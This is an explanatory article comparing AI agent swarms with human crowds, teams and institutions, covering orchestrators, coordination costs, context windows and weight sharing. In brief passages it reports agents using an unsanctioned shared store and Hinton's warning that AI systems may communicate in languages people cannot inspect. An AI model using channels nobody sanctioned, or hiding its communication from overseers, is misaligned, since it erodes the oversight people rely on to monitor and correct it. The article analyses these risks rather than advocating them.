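# AI agent swarms compared with human groups: solving problems, acting together and spreading information

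## What an AI swarm is and what is claimed for it

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that run at the same time and can share information. Researchers and software companies use them to look for faults in software, write programs, search the web and work on open problems in mathematics. Some researchers claim that a large swarm can solve problems, synchronise its actions and spread information or software faster than any group of people. This claim appeals to people who hope for faster science, but worries those who doubt that anyone could monitor thousands of agents at once.

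### Agents, tokens and context windows

Every agent contains a language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Tokens also measure work and cost, because each one takes computing power to produce. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Text outside it has no effect on what the model writes next.

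An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions towards a goal over many steps. When the model writes a request to use a tool (to search the web, open a file or run a program), the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. The model reads the longer text and continues until it finishes the task or uses up its allowance of tokens.

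Agents can communicate through tool calls. In *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), each agent had one tool for sending a message to a teammate or the whole team, and another for fetching unread messages. Reasoning, tool calls and messages all drew on the same token allowance, and every message an agent read took up room in its context window. Message traffic grows quickly as agents are added. If each of N agents writes to all the others once, the software has to deliver N × (N − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 240 for sixteen.

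### How agents work in groups

In the simplest arrangement, an agent calls a second agent, a subagent, much as it would call a search engine, sending an instruction and getting an answer back. This saves room in the first agent's context window, because an agent that does five unrelated subtasks in a row still has the text of the first four in its context window when it starts the fifth, as Epoch AI noted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reported that agents cooperate efficiently when the request and the result are both well defined, but have trouble when they must work together as long-lived peers.

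An orchestrator is an agent that divides the work, assigns it to other agents and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators. The orchestrator created its workers during the task and chose a role, a model, a set of tools and a portion of the problem for each. It could not use tools or answer alone, so a good result depended on how well it managed its workers. The models were better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results.

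Peer agents work without an orchestrator and usually have a shared store (a forum, file system or code repository) that all of them can read and write. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes one such store, the "blackboard", where agents post and read. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a command in the Antigravity programming tool, named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board while a verifier checks their work. A developer normally supplies the store, though Greenblatt (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned one. Jha and colleagues used no store and let the agents message each other directly. Their teams were copies of one model with no assigned leader, roles or turn order, and training determined whether a leader would emerge.

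### Which groups count as swarms

Writers disagree about what "swarm" means. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, kept close to the biological sense of ants and birds. Each of their agents saw a small patch of a grid around itself and could broadcast a short anonymous message to its neighbours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also defines a swarm by the absence of a central coordinator, whereas Gao and colleagues define it as a hierarchy under a single orchestrator. *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, objects that many products are marketed as swarms simply because their agents run in parallel. The management writer Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, uses the word for any large number of agents and would outlaw large swarms. Morris (2026), in *I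 study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms.

An AI swarm is many agents that run at the same time and can pass information to one another. It may or may not have a coordinator, since the claim made for swarms concerns what agents gain from one another, and they can gain it either way. A practical test is whether something one agent finds can change what another agent does before the work is over.

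Despite its name, OpenAI's 2024 framework Swarm falls outside the definition because its agents work one at a time. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), one agent works until another seems better suited, then hands over control along with some shared variables.

A thousand runs of the same agent on the same question, with a vote at the end, also fail the test, because no run affects any other. The vote can still improve the answer, because random errors tend to cancel. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* explains this effect for estimates made by crowds of people. If three runs each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. If all three use the same model and share its blind spots, the vote repeats the mistake. Agents that run in parallel on the same work without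 communicating are independent agents, and they are the natural control group for a swarm.

Whether an orchestrator with ten workers that never message each other counts as a swarm depends on the number of rounds. In *ODSA* (2026), a system of this type, each worker sees only the problem and its own instruction, and keeps no memory afterwards. But the orchestrator reads all the workers' solutions before it issues further instructions, which can refer to those solutions. One worker's discovery can therefore reach a later worker through the orchestrator, which is enough to make the group a swarm. If the orchestrator instead sends out ten instructions, collects ten answers and stops, no worker has influenced another, and any gain comes from dividing the work and merging the results.

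Agents that influence one another only through files they leave behind form a swarm, so long as other agents read the files while the work continues. Biologists call this stigmergy. Ants, for example, follow a scent trail without meeting the ant that laid it. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) describes an experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler that compared agents in a shared world, which served as their external memory, with unconnected agents. The connected agents did better mainly when success depended on building and maintaining a body of technology. Interaction helped less when the goal was a single record-setting object. The agents also came to specialise without being assigned roles.

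### Three claims in one

The claim that a swarm is "faster than any group of people" covers three abilities. A swarm might solve problems better, reaching a correct or useful result more often or sooner. It might act together better, with many agents making the same choice or moving at the same moment. It might spread things faster, whether facts among agents, messages among people, or software among machines. The extreme case of spreading software is self-replication, in which a program makes working copies of itself on other machines without a person starting each copy.

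Any one of these can be true without the others. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a thousand agents each chose between two meaningless options. There was no right answer and no reward for agreement, but the agents began to agree, so they acted in step without solving a problem. The reverse happened when Anthropic set 45 agents with a shared forum to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. If they had all done the same thing at once, they would have searched the same code 45 times.

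Information can also spread without helping a group much. Ruan and colleagues found that on several tasks the messages an agent had just received predicted its next action better than its view of its surroundings did, but the content of the messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. The models dated from early 2025, and current ones may use messages better, but any group can receive information without benefiting from it. The same tests also distinguished solving problems from synchronising, since one model excelled at the synchronisation task while others did well at pursuit and foraging. Software can spread without doing either, as an ordinary computer worm does when it crosses the internet.

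Acting alike does not prove that agents have coordinated, either. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them gave their own branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The company attributes such matches to the agents' shared model and similar context. This is correlated behaviour, which can occur without any messages between agents.

### Human groups, single agents and independent agents

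A swarm can be better than three different things, and beating one is little evidence that it beats the others. In an invented example, a company has a hundred large programs, each with one serious fault, and can confirm a reported fault immediately. It tries four ways of searching for the faults.

| Who searches | Total tokens | Elapsed time per program | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | none | two days | 60 of 100 |
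| One agent | 1 million | ten hours | 65 of 100 |
| Swarm of ten agents with a forum | 1 million | one hour | 70 of 100 |
| Ten independent agents | 1 million | one hour | 80 of 100 |

The swarm easily beats the engineers and narrowly beats the single agent, but it does worse than ten agents that do not communicate. The independent agents' figure comes from a formula used by Jha and colleagues, in which at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N if each attempt succeeds with probability p. If each agent alone finds the fault 15% of the time, all ten miss it with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%, so at least one finds it about 80% of the time. The swarm may have done worse because a confident early post sent everyone to the wrong file. A company that compared its swarm only with its engineers would have credited the forum for the swarm's success, although the agents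 would have done better without it.

The order can reverse on a different task. Suppose the fault shows up only when someone combines ten log files, and each agent can open just one. Independent agents then never succeed. In the swarm, one agent has to receive reports from the other nine. If each transfer works 95% of the time, all nine reports arrive with probability 0.95^9, or 63%. Each additional agent with its own file lowers that probability unless communication becomes more reliable.

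Each comparison tests something different. Only a comparison with a human group addresses the claim as people usually state it, and the group's size, skill and working time matter a good deal. For example, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* reports that, across six problem-solving tasks, teams of language-model agents scored 1.5 standard deviations above human teams for creativity. The advantage came from the novelty of the agents' ideas, which were about as useful as the human teams' ideas.

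Comparing a swarm with a single agent shows whether splitting the work helps only if they have a matched budget, meaning that both may use the same total number of tokens. Epoch AI cites a research system from Anthropic, with a lead agent and subagents, that outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have made good use of so many tokens within one context window. This is a fair point, but it supports dividing the work more than it supports communication between agents. Elapsed time should be reported separately, because a swarm can finish sooner and still do more work in total.

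Measuring what communication adds requires comparing a swarm with independent agents that do the same job. In Anthropic's comparison, a swarm of 45 agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview could search for flaws anywhere, while the independent agents were told to stay in the core parts of each project. The swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. Within the core parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

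### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

The mathematician Giansiracusa (2026) writes in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together, and Epoch AI expects most economically relevant tasks to divide well among agents. Supporters usually argue that software is fast and easy to copy, and since September 2026 they can also point to the 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search, but also writes that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy". Jha and colleagues warn that a swarm's gains can shrink or disappear when budgets are matched, although their own trained swarms beat independent agents. Hugging Face acknowledges in its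 guide to building swarms, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), that such systems are hard to get working, and Huxiu cites a 2026 study in which several agents did 80.8% better than one on some tasks and 70% worse on others. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, worries that agents that each behave well alone may together behave in ways nobody could have predicted from testing them individually.

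## How fast and how well human groups coordinate

A human group can be a crowd of many people who mostly do not know one another, a team of a few people doing one job, or an institution, such as a court or a university, with rules and roles that outlast its members. A fair comparison with a swarm has to specify the kind of group, because the three work at very different speeds. A crowd once searched the whole United States in nine hours, while a scientific journal can take months to check one paper.

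### Speech and reading

Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, which summarises a 2019 comparison of 17 languages. Depending on the language, a syllable carries from five bits, enough to pick one of 32 equally likely syllables, to eight bits, enough to pick one of 256. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less, about eight syllables a second at five bits each compared with five a second at eight bits each, so the rate of information is nearly the same. The figure measures how hard the next syllable is to guess, not how much a listener learns.

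Reading is somewhat faster than listening. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about five tokens a second, with most people between 175 and 300 words a minute. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute. Training cannot raise reading speed much, because the eyes take in only a few letters each time they stop, and they stop about four times a second. Above 1,000 words a minute, readers lose much of the meaning.

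These rates limit how much the members of a group can learn from each other. If 100 people each write a 500-word page and read everyone else's, each person spends about three and a half hours reading. With 1,000 people, the reading takes 35 hours, most of a working week. Meetings are slower because only one person can usefully speak at a time. If 100 people speak for three minutes each, the meeting takes five hours.

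### What groups lose as they grow

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard workers could push or pull a load, alone and together. Psychologists knew his results only second-hand until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. According to the usual figures, given in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979), one person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three people with 160 and eight with 248. Each member of the group of eight therefore contributed, on average, 49% of what one person pulled alone.

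The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the lost force grew in proportion to the number of pairs in the group. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two people form one pair, three form three and eight form 28. The loss was about 9 kilograms for two people, 29 for three and 256 for eight, or roughly 9 kilograms per pair. It seems to come from imperfect coordination, as if every pair had some chance of pulling in different directions or at different moments.

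A later experiment pointed to reduced effort as another cause. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people pulling a rope and let them believe that others were pulling with them, though they were pulling alone. They pulled at 90% of their usual strength with one imaginary partner and at 85% with two to six. Nobody else could get in their way, so they must have been trying less hard. This accounted for nearly all the loss that the same researchers had measured in real groups. Latane and his co-authors named this drop in effort social loafing. They also had students clap and shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six produced 40% of the sum of the sound pressures their members produced alone, although some of that loss came from sound waves cancelling out.

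In software, the best-known statement of the problem is Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which says that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) attributes this to the increasing effort needed to coordinate. That effort could rise quickly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Five people form 10 pairs, 50 form 1,225 and 500 form 124,750. If everyone spent half an hour a week with each colleague, each person would spend two hours a week on this in the group of five and about 250 hours in the group of 500, more than the 168 in a week. Each person in the group of 500 would also have 499 colleagues, well above the roughly 150 stable relationships that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thought a person could maintain.

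Large organisations avoid most of these links by having a hierarchy. A hierarchy of 500 people needs only 499 links, one between each person and their manager, but messages may have to pass through more people. If every manager has five subordinates, the most junior people are four levels below the head, and a message between two of them can take eight steps. If each step preserves the message 95% of the time, a message that takes eight steps arrives intact 66% of the time.

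In *Big Data = Big Insights* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues looked for Brooks's law in 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The teams ranged from two people to 1,711. After allowing for differences in how the developers worked together, the researchers found that output per person was 22% to 30% lower in teams twice the size. The larger team would still produce 40% to 56% more in total. If the same trend held, a team ten times the size would produce between three and four and a half times as much.

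Other researchers have instead found that output grows faster than team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one such result for projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the advantage began to shrink once a team had more than ten. Gote and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to poor data, and estimate that at least 96% of the repositories in the GitHub database they used are unsuitable for studying collaboration. Results can also depend on the software used to extract the data. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects with four such tools, and the conclusion of one study changed with the tool.

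The careful selection of projects makes the negative result more convincing, but the study isn't quite a test of Brooks's law, since nobody added people to late projects. It also counts everyone who contributed code as a full team member, so someone who fixes one small error lowers the average even if they slow nobody down.

### Teams on difficult problems

Pulling a rope requires little thought, so it is a poor measure of how well people solve problems together. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether a group that does well on one mental task also tends to do well on others, as individuals do. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources, then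 played draughts against a computer.

A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for 18%. The first factor also predicted how well a group played draughts. Across both studies, it correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups scored lower when a few people dominated the conversation. If these results hold, choosing highly intelligent members is not enough by itself to make a group perform well.

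In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six samples and found that a general intelligence factor for groups explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks. They suspected that groups who were barely trying had inflated even that small share. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) combined data from 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found support for a factor with three parts: collective memory, attention and reasoning. However, Woolley co-authored the original study, the reply and the new analysis, and independent teams have mostly failed to reproduce the factor in full. The idea that groups have a general intelligence is therefore plausible but far from settled.

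These tests rank human groups against each other. The first Polymath project instead gives an idea of how long a group takes to solve a hard problem. On 27 January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help with an unsolved problem. The participants used blogs and a wiki, which Gowers and Michael Nielsen described as a collective short-term working memory in an article quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009).

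The problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The theorem states that if the grid has enough dimensions, anyone who fills even a small fixed fraction of the squares must complete a line. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof, and Gowers wanted a simpler one for grids three squares wide. According to Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration*, 27 people contributed more than 800 comments, and after 37 days they had a proof that worked for grids of any width.

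The project's result was remarkable, though the group shrank to a handful of people once a promising approach appeared. The open invitation may therefore have helped mainly by bringing the right people and ideas together. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how long the same handful would have taken without the others.

### Pooling what members know

A group can choose badly even when its members together have all the facts they need. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this in 1985 with what researchers now call a hidden profile, where the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one.

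Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four good points about the first candidate. The second candidate has six good points, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each person sees four points against two and prefers the first candidate, although together they know six good points about the second.

Discussion doesn't fully solve this, because facts that everyone knows come up more often when more people can mention them. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6^3), compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. The discussion then covers about three of the first candidate's four points and between two and three of the second candidate's six. Larger groups make the imbalance worse, since a fact known to everyone in a group of six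 would come up 95% of the time.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies from 25 years of research. According to the summary in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, they found that groups often fail to share what only one member knows and tend to keep the option that most members preferred before the discussion. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) are more hopeful in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, arguing that a group can decide better than any of its members could alone if it discusses the information thoroughly and with little bias. One remedy would be for everyone to write down all they know before anyone states a preference, but everyone would then have to read it all, at 238 words a minute. Researchers have since also given hidden profiles to AI agents.

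### Mobilising a crowd

On 5 December 2009 the US defence research agency DARPA put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, 2011) reports that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did it in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after recruiting almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

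The team promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on. Because the payments halved at every step, they could never total more than $4,000 per balloon, which was exactly what the prize would cover. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* explains why this worked better than offering the finder $4,000. If only the finder were paid, every new recruit would be a competitor, so people would have a reason to keep quiet. People abroad, who had no chance of seeing a balloon, would gain nothing by spreading the word.

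Even so, recruitment did not quite sustain itself, because each member brought in only 0.80 others on average. A chain of invitations can grow without limit only if that average is above one. At 0.80, one person who joins directly leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.80), or five, members including themselves. This fits the team's numbers, since its recruits came from 845 separate starting points.

The team also had to work out which of its more than 200 balloon reports to believe. Only 30 to 40 were accurate, and some were deliberate lies. The organisers checked the reports by hand. Honest witnesses would describe the same place slightly differently, so identical descriptions looked suspicious, as did a report of a balloon in Florida that came from an internet address near Los Angeles. A Georgia Tech team of about 1,400 members, which promised its winnings to charity, phoned witnesses where it could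 and found nine balloons.

Between 50 and 100 other teams took part, and none found all ten balloons. In *Limits of Social Mobilization*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) warn that selected successes like MIT's may lead people to expect too much of crowds. In a later contest to find five people in five cities, a team described by Naroditskiy, McInerney and colleagues found three in less than 12 hours. MIT's nine hours are therefore closer to a crowd's best performance than to a typical one.

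### What institutions add

Crowds like these soon break up. Institutions are usually slower, but they have ways of deciding whom to trust and who should do what, which faster messages alone would not provide. Reputation is the simplest of these. One balloon team searched public posts and gave little weight to bare messages from new Twitter accounts with no followers. This was sensible because an established account takes time to build and its owner has something to lose by lying. Courts help strangers trust each other in a similar way, because a judge can order whoever breaks a contract to pay.

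Markets let people adjust to each other without talking. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it, even if they never learn what caused the shortage. The price replaces a huge number of messages between buyers and sellers.

Peer review is slow partly because a journal has to find specialists who did not write the paper and persuade them to read it. Their independence also makes the review useful, because a reviewer who shares the author's blind spots may miss the same mistakes.

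People in institutions also specialise for years. A surgeon or a tax lawyer gets better with practice, and colleagues learn whom to ask about what. Kommol and colleagues' model fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to develop ways of thinking together. Familiarity with the work seems to matter in software too, since Gote and colleagues found that developers produced less when more of their edits were to other people's code.

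## Why copies of a program might coordinate better than people

Human groups lose time because people read slowly, take years to train and can say only so much in a meeting. Some people also hold back effort when others will do the work. Software seems to avoid much of this, and the case that copies of one program could coordinate better than people rests on five premises:

1. Agents read and write faster than people.
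2. A trained agent can be copied at once, skills included.
3. Agents can share far more than speech carries.
4. Copies can predict one another.
5. Copies have no private interests.

If all five hold, a group of copies should lose less to coordination than a group of people of the same size. The copies still might not benefit from communicating, because fast reading and easy copying help ten independent agents as much as they help a swarm of ten. The case for communication depends on how much copies can share, how well they predict each other and whether they pursue the same goal.

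### Bostrom, Hinton and Patel

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his example of a software copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and, in the definition given on the EA Forum, must vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A swarm that is only good at finding software faults therefore doesn't qualify.

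*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists the advantages he expected digital minds to have. Their components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons, and duplicates could have the same goals and, in some designs, the same memories. The guide adds that a group must spend effort on communication that a single faster mind avoids. For example, someone working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

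Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, already brought together most of the premises. It covered copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Sotala thought all of these except copying depended on digital minds being easy to understand and modify.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes a narrower argument about how identical models learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he describes thousands of identical digital agents that look at different data and share what they learn by averaging.

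In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies these ideas to a whole company. He imagines a future Google in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central copy would absorb what the others learned and send out new specialists. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist to reduce the cost of doing business between strangers, and grow larger as their internal costs fall. If coordination between copies lowers those internal costs, their firms could become much larger than today's. The essay concerns AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and Patel was only 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work.

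### Reading and writing speed

A text of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A person reading 250 words a minute, slightly faster than the average adult, needs five hours to finish it. To time models on long texts, Epoch AI sent them extracts from old books, told them to reply only "OK", and measured how long the reply took to begin. Curves fitted to these measurements put the delay at 100,000 tokens at 1.3 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.8 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and just under four seconds for the larger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models were roughly 5,000 to 14,000 times faster than the person, about the speed of Bostrom's imaginary brain.

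The comparison overstates the models' speed advantage over people because the test measured only how fast the models take in text. It switched off their reasoning and included no questions about the books. On real work, the best models write out long reasoning before they answer. The top ten models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* take between 36 seconds and more than five minutes to begin an answer.

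A model writes much more slowly than it reads, because it can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to produce its own tokens one after another, since each depends on the ones before. At 80 tokens a second, a realistic speed for a large model, writing 100,000 tokens takes about 21 minutes, which is still far faster than a person can write. In a swarm where every agent waits for another agent's message, most of the elapsed time is spent on reasoning and writing, and little on reading.

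### Copying a trained agent

Sotala compares copying a digital mind, which costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it, with raising a child, which takes two to three decades and cost American parents between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years. Patel extends the idea to teams. If five agents have worked well together, a company could copy all five and put the copies on a thousand other projects, which it can't do with a human team.

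A trained model is a file of numbers, so an exact copy run on suitable hardware has the same abilities as the original. Starting another agent often doesn't require a new copy, because one copy loaded on a company's servers can run many agents at once. Computing power limits how many agents can run, and it makes sense to add them until the next one costs more to run than its work is worth.

A copied model has everything the original learned in training, but what an agent learns on the job is only in its context window and any files it has written. If an agent spends an hour finding out how a company's billing system works, a new agent running the same model won't know what it found unless someone copies that text too. The text is easy to copy, so an agent can be duplicated halfway through a project, which is impossible with a human engineer.

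Copying also reproduces every weakness, so a hundred copies of one agent have much the same blind spots, unlike a hundred engineers.

### Sharing weights and exchanging text

The numbers in a model's file are its weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model responds to text. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton describes a weight as the number of votes that one artificial neuron gives for switching on another.

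Suppose a weight is 2.4 and two copies of the model train on different texts. If the first copy's text would raise the weight to 2.5 and the second copy's text would leave it unchanged, averaging sets it to 2.45 in both. Averaging every weight this way lets each copy learn something from the text that only the other one read. With 10,000 copies, every copy benefits from what all 10,000 have read, according to *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of one of Hinton's lectures.

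Averaging works because digital copies use their weights in exactly the same way. No two brains are wired alike, so a complete record of one person's neural connections would be useless to anyone else. A student has to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

Hinton estimates that a sentence holds about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps ten bits a second, compared with trillions for models that share weights. His estimate of the advantage varies from "millions of times" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* to "billions" in the interview. The larger figure is reasonable. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, which a fast data-centre link carrying 400 billion bits a second would transfer in 40 seconds.

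However, agents in a swarm usually do none of this. Their weights stay fixed while they work, and they exchange text, as people do. By the same arithmetic, their advantage is much smaller with text. If a 20-word sentence holds 100 bits, each token carries a little under four bits, and an agent that writes 80 tokens a second sends about 300 bits a second.

| Channel | Bits a second | Compared with speech |
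|---|---|---|
| Speech, by Hinton's estimate | 10 | 1 |
| Text written by one agent | 300 | 30 times |
| Weights sent over one fast link | 400 billion | 40 billion times |

With the higher estimate of 39 bits a second for speech, the agent's advantage falls to about eight times. The weight figure also overstates how much the copies learn from each other, because they start out identical and nearly everything in one copy's file is already in the other's.

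Hinton's billions therefore apply to sharing during training and are not evidence about how agents in a working swarm share information. His argument helps explain why a single model knows so much, because many copies of it read different texts in training and pooled the results. A company could also train its next model on records of what its agents did, which would benefit every later agent. But that takes a new round of training, which is too late for agents that need each other's discoveries the same day.

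Besides text and weights, copies could share latent representations, the thousands of internal numbers a model computes while reading a token. Patel expects future copies to send these to each other directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This could convey far more information than text. If a model holds 10,000 such numbers for each token, at 16 bits each, that makes 160,000 bits, whereas choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most 18.

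Patel's footnotes suggest that a wider channel may not be better, because having to put a thought into a few tokens forces the sender to compress it, much as a good manager makes people keep things simple. Text also makes a swarm easier to supervise. According to Stellar Moments, Hinton warns that people will no longer be able to see how AI systems think once the systems develop more efficient languages of their own.

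So agents can share more than people can through speech, but how much more depends on the channel. With the text that swarms use today, each agent that writes can share roughly ten to thirty times as much. Any number of agents can also read the same message at once.

### Finite context windows

An agent can't use a message that doesn't fit in its context window, which could limit how well copies coordinate. Nearly all the leading models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard have a window of about a million tokens. A person would need more than 50 hours to read that much, but a large swarm can fill the window with messages quickly.

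In the earlier example, 1,000 people exchanged 500-word pages, and each person needed 35 hours to read them all. Each of 1,000 agents would have to read about 666,000 tokens, which would take Claude Sonnet 5 about nine seconds by Epoch AI's measurements. With 10,000 agents, the pages come to 6.7 million tokens, and no agent can take them all in, however fast it reads.

In practice the limit is lower. By default, OpenAI's programming agent Codex replaces older text with a summary before the context reaches 272,000 tokens, about 400 of those pages. Long contexts are also expensive because the operator pays for an agent's whole context again at every step. At Anthropic's discounted price of $0.50 per million tokens for text that a model has recently read, keeping all 1,000 pages in an Opus 5 agent's context would cost 33 cents a step, or $333 for 1,000 agents to take one step each. Text that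 fits doesn't always help either, because similar passages in a long context can confuse a model, as Epoch AI points out about large programs.

Faster reading allows a group of agents to grow larger before it needs ways to limit what each agent reads, but it doesn't remove the need for them. Agents can leave pages in a shared store and search for the few that matter, or an orchestrator can read reports and pass on summaries. These are good solutions, but human organisations use them too, with the same drawbacks. A search misses a page when the agent doesn't know what to look for, and a summary leaves out details that seemed unimportant to whoever wrote it.

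Limited context windows are also a reason to split a job among several agents. But Epoch AI expects large gains only where the parts need little shared context, and it considers the share of tasks that can be split this way an open question. Swarms may therefore be best suited to jobs that require little communication between agents.

### Predicting a copy

People often misunderstand each other because the same word means slightly different things to different people. Sotala suggests that copies of a program would have this problem less, since they would connect words to ideas in nearly the same way. An agent might also predict what a copy will do by considering what it would do itself, and the two could then coordinate without sending a message.

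According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context, so agents that share all three tend to behave in correlated ways.

However, acting alike is different from predicting each other, and the two sometimes conflict. Suppose ten agents have ten files to check and can't communicate. If each picks a file at random, they will check between six and seven different files on average. If they all reason identically and pick the file that looks most suspicious, they will check only one. An agent that predicted its copies well would foresee this and choose differently, but its copies would make the same prediction and might all switch to the same second choice. They need something to distinguish them, such as a number from one to ten for each agent. They can then all follow the rule "take the file with your number" and cover every file without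 communicating.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that current agents don't make good use of their similarity. When the company asked a swarm to build impressive things, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have asked the other agents first. Those on similar projects ran into similar failures. The 18 agents that gave their code the same name seem not to have expected their copies to think of it too.

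Copies also become less alike as they work. At 80 tokens a second, an agent can add 288,000 tokens to its context in an hour, while its copy may be working on something else. To predict exactly what the copy will do next, the agent would need the copy's whole context and would have to run the model on it, which takes as much computation as letting the copy act and reading the result. Even then the prediction could be wrong, since models usually choose their words with some randomness.

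In 2010, Shulman proposed that software copies of human brains could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could make their values drift far from the original's. Developers can do the same with agents by ending each one after a short job and starting again from the same point, but whatever an agent learned is lost unless it wrote it down. Drift can also be useful, because agents with different contexts may try different approaches.

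Copies of a program are certain to start out alike because of how the software works, but that doesn't guarantee they will use their similarity to coordinate. Finding out whether they do requires experiments, preferably ones in which success depends on agents doing different things, since correlated behaviour alone can't produce that.

### Private interests and conflicting instructions

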